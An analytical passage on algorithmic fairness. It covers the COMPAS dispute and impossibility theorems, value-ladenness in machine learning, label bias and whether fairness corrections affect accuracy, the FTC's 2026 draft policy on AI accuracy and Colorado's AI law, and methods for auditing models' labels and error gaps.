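In 2016, the news organization ProPublica compared more than 7,000 COMPAS assessments with arrests over the following two years. As Johnson recounts, the program wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants, and it more often wrongly rated White defendants as low risk. The developer, Northpointe, defended the scores by a different standard, saying that people with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

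Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and police rearrest 45 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. The table compares a model whose labels mean the same in both groups with one that has the same error rates in both. The two models make almost the same number of mistakes in total (470 and 475).

| | Equal meaning, A | Equal meaning, B | Equal error rates, A | Equal error rates, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
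| People labelled high risk | 500 | 200 | 425 | 350 |
| Rearrested, of those labelled high risk | 70% | 70% | 74% | 60% |
| Rearrested, of those labelled low risk | 20% | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| False alarms, of those not rearrested | 27% | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| Misses, of those rearrested | 22% | 53% | 30% | 30% |

With the first model, someone from group A who will not be rearrested is three times as likely to get a high-risk label as someone from group B who will not be rearrested. With the second, people labelled high-risk have a 60 per cent chance of rearrest in group B and a 74 per cent chance in group A, so a judge who treats all high-risk labels alike will be too harsh on group B.

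No cleverer model can satisfy both standards unless it makes no false alarms. Write p for the base rate, v for the share of people labelled high risk who are rearrested, and m for the share of rearrested people whom the model missed. Then:

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − v)/v false alarms, and the other terms convert that ratio into a share of the people who are not rearrested. If v and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the false-alarm rates must differ, unless v is 1. Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg and colleagues proved results of this kind in 2016. These results apply equally to judges who decide without a computer.

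According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, comparative accounts of fairness share the principle that like cases should be treated alike. ProPublica in effect compared people who later behaved the same way, while Northpointe compared people with the same score. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* notes that some philosophers, including Brian Hedden, deny that unequal false-alarm rates are unfair at all.

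Johnson thinks the dispute is about how much harm errors do. In her view, people who object to the false alarms believe that wrongly flagging Black defendants does enough harm to require stronger evidence. She adds that the US justice system already harms Black people disproportionately, so the same mistake may hurt them more. Defenders also argue from risk, because they expect judges to be more biased without the scores.

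This explains much of the disagreement, but weighing how bad each mistake is does not by itself lead to equal error rates. If a false alarm is equally bad for everyone, the threshold formula gives both groups the same threshold, which can leave their false-alarm rates as far apart as 27 and 9 per cent. If a false alarm is worse for group A, the formula gives A a higher threshold, but A's rate would match B's only by coincidence. Someone who insists on equal rates also cares about how mistakes are distributed between the groups. Johnson herself doubts that spreading the risk of error equally is always the best policy. Part of the dispute is also factual, since researchers can study whether judges do worse without scores.

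The conflict would remain even with unlimited data, because the table already assumes that everyone's outcome is known, so the conflict is not a case of underdetermination. Sterkenburg suggests treating a fairness criterion as part of the goal that a developer sets before asking how to generalize from the data. Better data could still change the base rates, since ProPublica counted rearrests, which can misstate how many people reoffended.

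### Values as causes and values as reasons

"Value-laden" can mean different things, which Sterkenburg separates using a distinction from the philosopher Ward. One meaning is that values can cause a choice. For example, a post office that wants to save money pays for a program to read postcodes, and everything its engineers do follows from that wish. In this sense, every model people use is value-laden, as are other things people build, such as bridges.

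Values can also be reasons for a choice, by either motivating it or justifying it. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing home votes for more generous health benefits for the elderly. His motive is profit, but the need to reduce inequalities in health care may still justify the vote. An engineer might likewise choose a simple model because it lets them finish before the weekend, although the best justification for the choice is that simple models generalize better from small samples.

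Sterkenburg argues that developers often have reasons of this second, epistemic kind. If the permitted set of functions is limited enough and the training examples are a large random sample, the function with the fewest training errors will very probably do almost as well on new cases as the best function in the set. This gives developers a reason to minimize training errors rather than maximize them, whatever their politics. But the guarantee only compares functions within the set, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) stresses that no set has an absolute justification.

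Knowledge of the problem can help people choose the set. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits from US mail. They designed it on the assumption that a detector for a feature such as a stroke is likely to be useful all over an image. This is a belief about shapes, and they had good evidence for it.

Other considerations affected how they put the design into practice. They trained the network on squared error, partly because the training method needs a smooth penalty and a simple count of mistakes is not smooth. Their digits came from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York, and the network failed on some writing styles missing from the training set. Sterkenburg concludes that such choices always involve more than epistemic reasons, though he leaves open whether mathematical convenience is a value in Johnson's sense.

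If convenience counts as a value, a model can be value-laden without anyone having made an interesting moral choice. But convenience can matter morally when it harms particular people. If the network misread the sevens of immigrants who had learned to write them with a bar, their letters would arrive late, and someone would have to decide whether the delays justified collecting more samples.

The reply is also less secure for current networks. The classical guarantee needs a limited set of functions, but modern networks have so many parameters that the theory does not explain why they generalize well. Sterkenburg also does not try to refute the argument from inductive risk, which he reports is generally considered the strongest.

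### Biased data or biased algorithms?

In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a blurred but recognizable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the network had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on a data set from Senegal would make everyone look African.

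Stinson objects that algorithms can be biased too, if an algorithm is a set of rules for a particular task. Her simplest example is alphabetical order. In the 2000 US census, 6.8 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of White people. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names contained no errors, so correcting the data would not have removed the bias.

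Likewise, a machine learning program that recommends films based on what similar users liked cannot recommend a new film that nobody has rated, even if every existing rating is accurate. A program that always picks the most common kind of face that fits a blur has the same fault as a majority vote on labels, whichever group is in the majority. LeCun was probably right that different training faces would have changed the Obama picture, but they would not have removed this fault.

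Alphabetical order harmed those pupils only because teachers were scarce. Stinson once supervised an exam in a hall where all but one of about 80 students with Z names were Asian, and no one was harmed, because the hall was as good as the others. She accepts that the bias depends on how a rule is used. If LeCun meant only the mathematics, he and Stinson could agree about much of this. They would still disagree about what to fix. The Toronto boards, for instance, could have drawn lots instead of using alphabetical order.

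### Whose theory of justice?

People who agree that values enter a model may still disagree about which values should count. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, object that the leading accounts of algorithmic bias presuppose egalitarianism, the view that inequality is always at least partly wrong. Calling a model biased, in a regulation or a campaign, amounts to demanding that someone change it. They argue that people may press such demands on others only if nobody could reasonably disagree. They count a disagreement as reasonable only if both sides have equally good evidence, reason flawlessly and want to do what is right.

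In the paper's example, trained graders detect 90 per cent of serious cases of a diabetic eye disease. A program detects 97 per cent in ethnic group M and 100 per cent in everyone else. Both groups gain, but a gap opens between them. An egalitarian would see something wrong with this, while someone who thinks justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone would not. If the program detected only 89 per cent in group M, its members would get worse care than before, which would be unjust under every theory of justice the paper considers.

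Muralidharan and colleagues also deny that everyone who adds to an unjust pattern acts wrongly. They would call a model biased against a group only if three conditions hold:

- It is less accurate for that group.
- Its use violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice.
- Nobody could reasonably deny that its users caused the violation by neglecting their responsibilities.

They are right that "objectionable" in the definition of societal bias requires a theory of justice, but their own standard is not neutral either. When reasonable people disagree, it adopts the least demanding theory, so the people who bear a model's errors must go on bearing them. They also rely partly on a moral judgment about cases to decide which theories are reasonable. They call versions of libertarianism that permit private discrimination unreasonable, partly because these imply that a banker who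 discriminates does nothing wrong.

Whether a model meets the accuracy condition also depends on the target. The hospital algorithm, for example, predicted cost accurately but not illness. People would have to agree on the target before applying the definition.

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) proposed that organizations justify automated decisions by the democratic ideal of "public reason". Benton, in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, replies that someone should first audit the moral assumptions a society takes for granted. Agreement would do little to help a minority if the shared assumptions were the source of the injustice.

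### Which values belong in a model?

If developers cannot keep all values out, they need a way to tell legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* sorts the proposals by where they draw the line. The examples in the last column apply each to a tool like COMPAS:

| What makes an influence legitimate | Example for a risk score |
|---|---|
| The value itself is a good one | Concern for racial justice may influence the design |
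| It has good consequences, often meaning good performance | Any influence is acceptable if predictions stay accurate |
| It plays a proper role | Concern for liberty may raise the standard of evidence for detention |
| It meets other people's expectations | The developer follows standards that courts rely on |
| It arises in a sound social system | Defendants and critics can challenge the design |

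Each approach has a difficulty. People disagree about which values are good, testing performance requires someone to choose a measure of it, and standards and institutions can themselves be unjust.

The paper proposes judging all such rules by whether they lead to models that suit their purpose, users and setting. An accurate medical program can still fail if doctors trust it too much or too little, so by this test the paper rejects the view that any influence is acceptable if the model performs well. The test is useful, but it assumes that the purpose is acceptable. The paper allows people to reject a purpose, and they would need a moral argument to do so.

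Douglas's rule about roles is the easiest to apply to a single decision. It allows values to affect how much evidence someone demands, but not to take the place of evidence. A court that dislikes imprisonment may require a higher risk before it detains anyone, but the developer of its risk model may not report a 40 per cent risk as 20 per cent. The rule also helps with Danks and London's example of a developer who trains a healthcare model on a desired distribution of care. The developer is using values to set a goal if they present the result as a plan for who should get treatment, but is replacing evidence with values if they present it as a forecast of who will get it.

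## Does correcting for societal bias make a model less accurate?

Correcting a model for societal bias can make it less accurate if the labels are right. If past decision-makers mislabeled some people, the correction can make it more accurate, even though the model will score lower when tested against the same records.

### When the records are wrong

Suppose 100 people from group B applied for a job. Fifty were qualified, and a model can identify all 50 from their applications. But the managers who supplied the labels wrongly recorded 30 of the 50 as unqualified, so the records list 20 qualified applicants and 80 unqualified ones.

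| Rule for group B | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 80% | 50% |
| Accept the 50 qualified applicants | 70% | 100% |

Among the 50 applications from qualified people, 30 are labeled "unqualified". A model trained to match as many labels as possible will therefore reject all 50.

Now add 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 are qualified and all have correct labels. The developer can require equal opportunity, which here means accepting the same share of the recorded-qualified applicants in each group:

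| Rule for both groups | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy | Equal opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the qualified in A and nobody in B | 90% | 75% | No |
| Accept the qualified in both | 85% | 100% | Yes |
| Accept nobody | 65% | 50% | Yes |

Without the requirement, the model accepts nobody from B, because that fits the records best. With the requirement, the model can reject everyone in B only if it also rejects everyone in A, which adds 50 errors. The model now fits the records best by accepting the qualified applicants in both groups, and the developer doesn't need to know which 30 labels are wrong. A developer who tested only against the records would report that the requirement lowered accuracy by 5 points, even though it raised accuracy by 25 points when measured against the correct labels.

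### What the correction assumes

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved a general version of this result. Write r for group B's share of the population and η for the share of people in each group whom even the best rule gets wrong, because applications don't reveal everything. A share ν of B's qualified members have the wrong label. Some people may also be missing from the data, so β₊ and β₋ are the shares of B's qualified and unqualified members who remain in it. Equal opportunity leads the model to the best rule if:

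(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

The part before the plus sign measures how strongly group A's records favour the best rule over rejecting everybody. The part after it does the same for group B, and is negative when most of the promising people in B have the label "unqualified". The correction works as long as the sum is positive. In the hiring example it is, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4. A similar condition rules out a model that accepts everyone.

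The correction can fail if qualifications are harder to predict. Suppose 50 applicants in each group look promising, but only 35 of those are qualified, along with 15 of the other 50 (η = 0.3). The managers again mislabel 60 per cent of B's qualified applicants:

| Rule for both groups | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the promising in A and nobody in B | 75% | 60% |
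| Accept the promising in both | 64% | 70% |
| Accept nobody | 65% | 50% |

The left side of the formula is now −0.02. Equal opportunity still excludes the rule that accepts people only from A, but rejecting everyone now fits the records slightly better than accepting the promising applicants in both groups. The correction would therefore lead the model to reject everyone, lowering true accuracy from 60 to 50 per cent. This failure is less likely when group B is smaller. If B is at most a quarter of the population, the correction works for any η below a third, as long as some of B's qualified members are labelled correctly.

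The theorem also assumes that data is unlimited and that the mistakes fall at random on B's qualified members. Its most contestable assumption is that both groups have the same share of qualified people. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but point to crimes that groups commit at similar rates even though police arrest them at very different rates. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to any distribution of data, provided that the most accurate rule available is fair and robust. That is still an assumption about the truth, one that nobody can confirm from biased records.

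The result also depends on which fairness requirement is used. Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it also requires equal false-alarm rates. In the original hiring example, the best rule accepts none of the applicants recorded as unqualified in group A, but 30 of the 80 in group B. The managers recorded those 30 as unqualified by mistake, so accepting them counts as a false-alarm rate of 37.5 per cent, and equalized odds excludes the best rule.

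Equal acceptance rates would work in that example, because half of each group is qualified. They fail when qualified people are missing from the data. If 25 of group B's 50 qualified applicants were missing, the best rule would accept 25 of the remaining 75 applicants, or a third, compared with half of group A.

A developer can instead give more weight to B's positive labels until their share matches A's. This works if the data have only wrong labels or only missing people, but when both errors occur, they can cancel out in the share. Suppose B has 20 qualified members and 60 unqualified ones, the same proportion as in A. If 40 of the unqualified members are missing from the data and 10 of the qualified ones are labeled unqualified, the data contain 40 people, 10 of them labeled qualified. The share is still a quarter, so the developer sees nothing to correct. But accepting only B's qualified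 members fits the data no better than rejecting everyone in B, because each disagrees with 10 labels.

### When the records are right

Suppose instead that every label is correct, that group A has 50 qualified applicants out of 100 and group B has 20, and that the model can recognize them all. It makes no mistakes until someone requires equal acceptance rates:

| Accepted in each group | Qualified people rejected in A | Unqualified people accepted in B | True accuracy |
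|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 85% |
| 35 | 15 | 15 | 85% |
| 50 | 0 | 30 | 85% |

Accuracy falls from 100 to 85 per cent at any acceptance rate between 20 and 50 per cent. The employer's choice of rate determines whether qualified people in A lose jobs or unqualified people in B get them. Equal opportunity would not reduce accuracy here, because a model that accepts every qualified person already satisfies it. "Correcting for bias" can therefore mean a requirement that lowers a model's accuracy by 15 points or one that doesn't lower it at all.

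When predictions are imperfect, requiring equal opportunity can also lower accuracy. The best rule that meets a requirement cannot fit the same labels better than the best rule without it, so the requirement can raise accuracy only if the training labels differ from the ones that matter.

An analyst may be unable to tell from the data whether a correction will make a model more accurate. In the earlier example, 20 of the 50 promising applications from group B were labelled "qualified" and 30 were not. If the managers were wrong about the 30, accepting all 50 instead of rejecting them raises true accuracy in B from 50 to 100 per cent. If the managers were right, because of something the applications leave out, the same change lowers it from 80 to 70 per cent. The training data are identical in both cases. The employer could find out by hiring some of those 30 applicants and seeing how they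 do.

### Tests with known errors

To check a correction properly, researchers need a second set of labels without the errors. They rarely have one, so some add errors to data themselves. In 2019, Wick and colleagues added increasing amounts of wrong labels and unrepresentative sampling, and argued that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was a false notion. *How to be fair?* (2024) recounts that, under unrepresentative sampling, every fairness method they tried failed except one that learned partly from unlabelled examples. A standard reweighting method had the opposite weakness, handling unrepresentative sampling but not wrong labels.

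Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, use a different kind of reweighting. They assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness requirement, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as their amount of bias allows. It follows that a developer can undo the bias without changing any label, by counting some examples more than others:

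1. Train a model and check whether a group receives too few positive predictions.
2. If it does, give more weight to that group's positive examples and less to its negative ones.
3. Train again, and repeat until the model meets the requirement.

For the model to accept the 50 promising applicants in group B, a positive label would have to count more than 1.5 times as much as a negative one, because 20 of these applicants have positive labels and 30 have negative ones.

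Jiang and Nachum tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. They labelled a random 20 per cent of the training pictures "2", whatever digit they showed. They then trained models on the altered labels and scored them against the true ones. An ordinary model was right 88.18 per cent of the time. Their method reached 96.16 per cent, compared with 89.79 and 94.05 per cent for two older fairness methods and 97.85 per cent for a model trained on the true labels.

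But the researchers had told the method to aim for the true share of 2s, which is about 10 per cent, whereas the share in the damaged labels was about 28 per cent. If 28 per cent of the digits really had been 2s, aiming for 10 per cent would have pushed the model towards wrong answers. In hiring or lending, nobody can look up the true share.

Their results on ordinary benchmarks look much worse. When they required equal acceptance rates, the error rose from 14.15 to 16.51 per cent in predicting who earned more than $50,000, and from 11.62 to 30.06 per cent in predicting which US communities had high crime. They could score these models only against the recorded labels. People usually know roughly what they earn, so much of the loss of accuracy on income may be real. It is harder to say how much of the loss on crime is real, because those labels depend partly on what people report and police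 record.

*ABCFair* (2024), a comparison of fairness methods, avoids the problem by using a school performance dataset that has both a biased and an unbiased label for each case. The models learned from the biased labels. As they became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against the biased labels but rose when measured against the unbiased ones. Methods that had seemed to offer a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a researcher who ranks fairness methods on biased data may recommend the wrong one. These results come from only one dataset, and somebody had to judge which of its labels were unbiased.

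### The order on "truthful outputs"

The US government has also entered this argument. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks a national AI policy in place of differing state laws. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the order singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that could "force AI models to produce false results". Trump's July 2025 order on federal purchasing similarly contrasted accuracy with ideology, but it applied only to what the government buys.

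"Truthful" has a clear meaning when a chatbot gives the date of a battle, but it is harder to apply to a score that ranks job applicants. A score of 0.2 for someone in group B may accurately summarize the managers' labels but be a poor estimate of whether that person can do the job.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC issued its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 1 July 2026 and took comments until 31 July. The draft relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the agency's long-standing test, a company deceives people if what it says, leaves out or does is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them.

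As Arnold & Porter summarize it, the argument for applying that test to AI goes like this:

1. AI companies have told customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to do what the user asks as accurately as technology and resources allow.
2. Customers therefore reasonably expect truthful and accurate output.
3. A company that deliberately steers its system towards some other goal, without telling them, misleads them.

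The FTC's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology do not count, but a company must not lie about how often they happen. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* lists profit and a wish to shape public opinion as motives the FTC has in mind besides ideology. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, the draft policy exempts cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the First Amendment does not protect.

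A company can avoid the charge by being open about its aims. According to a passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company must make clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of those that customers asked for or would expect. A line in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising contradicts, may not be enough.

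There is a good case for much of this. Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks applicants by expected sales, and the seller secretly adjusts it so that equal shares of each group reach the top. If the sales records were right, the employer gets worse choices than it paid for and has no easy way to notice. It might have accepted the adjustment if asked. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that secretly favours its owner's advertisers. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) supports the draft to that extent, saying that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it goals materially different from those they would expect.

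Sayyed adds that other parts of the draft depart from the FTC's usual analysis. The draft's weakest step is probably its claim that the whole industry has made one implied promise. Earlier cases concerned statements by particular companies. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) cites DoNotPay's claims about its "robot lawyer" as an example. A company that sells a hiring tool as both accurate and fair has made a different promise, and its customers may expect the tool to be both.

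### What happened to Colorado's law

The summary of *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes the disputed Colorado rules as "already repealed", while the FTC refers to a "recently revised" act. Both descriptions are partly right, because Senate Bill 26-189, which Colorado enacted on 14 May 2026, replaced the earlier version of the act. The December order targeted the old version, while the FTC's draft mainly targeted the new one.

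The original act gave AI companies broad duties to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact, which means putting a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. These duties covered foreseeable uses by a company's customers. The FTC objects that the revised law still lets people hold AI companies liable for discrimination that results from how customers use their products. It expects a company facing this liability to alter its outputs to protect itself. If the company does so without adequately disclosing it, the FTC would treat this as deception, and obeying state law would be no defence.

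The FTC is describing an incentive, which is a weaker claim than the order's phrase about forcing models to produce false results. A company worried about liability could replace a bad label, as the makers of the hospital algorithm did when they combined cost with health, and this can make the tool more accurate for its real purpose. It could also impose equal acceptance rates on correct records, which would make the tool less accurate.

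The draft also says that federal law overrides a state law "to the extent it conflicts" with the federal scheme, and the FTC (2026) repeats this wording in its announcement. But the allowance for disclosure weakens this argument. If a company can adjust its model to satisfy Colorado and tell its customers about the change, it can obey both governments, and Colorado has not required it to deceive anyone. Arnold & Porter expect states to make a similar argument. They also give a possible reply, that a state law can be invalid because it obstructs the purpose of a federal one, even when a company could comply with both. The FTC might say that Colorado's law makes hidden adjustments more likely, since companies may find them hard to disclose fully.

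A policy statement cannot settle this question by itself. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the FTC's draft is not a rule and creates no new obligations. Before the draft appeared, TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026) had cited to the FTC a 2019 Trump order that told agencies to treat such guidance as non-binding. The FTC voted 2–0 to approve the draft for comment. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when the agency issued a separate statement on disparate impact, as Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* describes.

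### Objections to the draft

Civil rights and consumer groups mostly asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil rights organization, objects that the FTC "naively assumes" that AI companies mainly want to give people the best and most accurate outputs. The assumption may well be naive, but the FTC's legal theory depends on what companies led their customers to expect, not on what the companies wanted.

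The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, makes a stronger point about customers' expectations. Colorado's law covers fields in which state and federal law have long prohibited similar discrimination by people. An employer who buys a hiring tool presumably expects to be able to use it legally. If so, a seller who adjusts the tool to comply with discrimination law is meeting that expectation. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) also denies that complying with state AI laws is deceptive. It remains unclear how much a seller would have to disclose. Arnold & Porter doubts that a general notice that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would satisfy the FTC.

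The National Consumer Law Center disputes the statistical premise. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, its director of racial justice advocacy, Odette Williamson, says that testing systems and removing bias "make systems more accurate, not less", and the group adds that many systems learn from data that reflect past discrimination. This is true of the managers who mislabelled 30 qualified people, but not of equal acceptance rates when the records are correct and the groups differ. Officials applying the FTC's draft would make the opposite mistake if they treated any departure from the recorded data as a loss of accuracy.

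Free-speech objections come from across the political spectrum. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the two groups and EFF raise the First Amendment, the limits of the FTC's authority and the vagueness of its terms. They also point out that a language model's output is not a ground truth that a company could depart from. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that laws like Colorado's make companies alter their products' output, but does not want the FTC to decide what is true either.

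Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it would act only against misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply works best when a company has made a specific claim, and is weaker if an official must first decide whether an answer about, say, the causes of poverty is "objective".

Some objections to the draft go too far. Free Press, a media advocacy group, warns that the FTC could punish a company whose model included information about a historical injustice such as slavery. But the draft's example is a developer who distorts facts to make up for an injustice, which an accurate account of slavery does not do. The concern is more reasonable for disputed subjects because the draft's key terms are so vague. Free Press (2026) also stresses in its comment to the FTC that the agency must still show a material misrepresentation or omission likely to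 mislead reasonable customers.

### Accurate about what?

ZwillGen mainly criticizes the FTC for assuming that a model has a natural state until somebody interferes with it. Before a model produces anything, its developers have chosen the labels, the penalty for errors and which text to keep. A company that trains a hiring tool on managers' ratings has already steered it towards the managers' opinions, so correcting later for their mistakes replaces one deliberate choice with another.

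The criticism does not defeat every version of the FTC's theory, because the law can judge a model against the customer's purpose (T* in the two-part error) instead of the model's original state. By that standard, an uncorrected tool can also be deceptive. If a seller advertises a tool that finds the sickest patients, but knows it predicts cost and doesn't disclose this, customers are relying on an objective they did not ask for. The FTC's draft focuses on companies that change outputs for ideological reasons or to comply with state laws, but the argument about undisclosed objectives applies at least as well to a badly chosen label.

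Several questions in this dispute are easy to run together, although they need different evidence:

| Question | Kind of question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company lead customers to expect? | Legal | Advertising, contracts and surveys of customers |
| Does Colorado's law conflict with federal law? | Legal | The two statutes and a court's ruling |
| Do the labels match what the customer wants to know? | Statistical | A separate measure of the same trait |
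| Did the correction bring predictions closer to it? | Statistical | A test against that separate measure |
| Should the customer select on that trait alone? | Moral and political | Argument about what the selection is for |

A court ruling on whether a seller hid a correction from its customers would not show whether the correction made the tool more accurate, because a seller could hide an improvement or fully disclose a change that made the tool worse. The employer who wants good sales staff could test accuracy by comparing the original and corrected rankings with later sales by people hired from both groups, including some whom the original tool would have rejected.

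## How can developers detect and test the value judgments in a model?

Checking a hiring tool against later sales takes months and requires the employer to hire some people the tool would have rejected. Developers can first run easier checks on the data and models they already have. These checks can show how much a result depends on a choice someone made, but developers still have to decide what to value.

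### Why does a model make more mistakes for one group?

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error into noise, bias and variance, then compare the groups:

gap = |(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|

To find out which part is responsible, a developer can plot each group's error against the amount of training data:

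1. Train the model many times on random samples of increasing size, and record each group's average error on people left out of the training.
2. Fit a curve to each group's results. Such curves usually follow error = a × n^(−b) + d, where n is the number of training examples from the group and d is a floor that more data cannot lower.
3. If the gap is still closing as n grows, collect more records.
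4. If the floors differ, try a more flexible model. If that doesn't help, the inputs probably reveal less about one group, so look for new ones.

Suppose a model's error rate is 0.15 + 1/√n for group A and 0.20 + 1/√n for group B, where n is the number of records from that group. With 10,000 records from A and 400 from B, the error rates are 16 and 25 per cent. Collecting 9,600 more records from B would lower its error rate to 21 per cent and narrow the gap from 9 percentage points to 5. Closing the rest of the gap would require a better model or better inputs.

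Chen and colleagues tried this on the Adult income data. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in missed high earners shrank by 40 per cent. Their curves implied that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. They then looked for the people who accounted for the gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41 per cent of high-earning women and 16 per cent of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54 per cent of the women and 46 per cent of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing "manager" into finer categories, since the existing inputs may explain men's pay better than women's.

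A group's size does not reliably predict how accurate a model will be for that group. In a second test, on notes about 25,879 intensive-care patients, predictions of death were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4 per cent of the sample, even though White patients made up 71 per cent.

All of these errors are measured against the recorded label. The hospital algorithm that used cost in place of need predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so its developers would have seen little reason to worry in the error curves. Chen and colleagues exclude historical bias in labels from their work, and a developer who suspects it needs evidence other than the label.

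### Does the label measure what people mean by it?

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adapt their methods to machine learning. They call the idea someone wants to measure a construct, and ask how far a measure captures it, which is its validity. A developer can apply the approach to labels as follows:

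1. Write down the concept in words. If people use it in several senses, say which one the model is meant to capture.
2. Before comparing labels, list what a good measure should rise and fall with, and what it should be unrelated to.
3. Check every candidate label against the list.

A good measure of medical need, for example, should be higher for patients with worse blood pressure and for those who later have emergencies. It should not fall because a patient lives far from a clinic. Cost does fall for that reason, and a count of diagnoses may too. Blood tests avoid this problem, but only for patients who have had them.

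A measure should also produce similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose effectiveness score, based on pupils' test results, was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Few teachers change that much in a year. A similar model gave another teacher a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents.

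Agreement between two measures is reassuring only if the second one is sound. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably agree with other risk scores based on arrests, but this agreement would not show that the scores measure the risk of offending. The same caution applies when language models agree about a chatbot's political slant. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models as judges. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that this kind of validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation, and cites evidence that tests of AI agents do not support the productivity claims people base on them.

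Correlations cannot settle what "need" should mean. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about such questions openly, because people find it harder to challenge a value judgment that affects them when it is expressed as mathematics.

### Ranking the same people twice

A label audit compares the outcome a model predicts with the one its users want it to predict. The Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) tells health organizations to describe the ideal target "before we ever touch the data". TechTarget reports that the playbook has them fill in a table listing each algorithm with its ideal target, actual target and risk of bias. They should then fix or abandon algorithms that fall short, and keep checking the others.

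When two candidate outcomes are on record, a developer can also count whom the choice affects. Suppose a programme has 100 places for 1,000 patients, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The developer ranks everyone by cost, then by number of chronic illnesses, and compares the top 100:

| | Selected by both | Only by cost | Only by illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| Group B | 10 | 5 | 20 |
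| Total | 65 | 35 | 35 |

Group B's share rises from 15 to 30 per cent, but 35 places go to different people, more than twice as many as the change in the group's share suggests. Of those 35 places, 15 go to members of group A. The developer can compare the 35 people who lose a place with the 35 who gain one, using a measure that neither ranking used, such as emergency admissions the following year. If those who gain a place have many more emergencies, the illness ranking is better at finding people heading for a crisis, though whether the programme is meant for those people is a separate decision.

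### How wrong would the labels have to be?

When there is no second outcome to compare, a developer can assume a certain amount of error in the labels, calculate the highest and lowest results that this error allows, and repeat with larger amounts of error. Rambachan and colleagues applied this method, called sensitivity analysis, to loan applicants with no recorded outcome.

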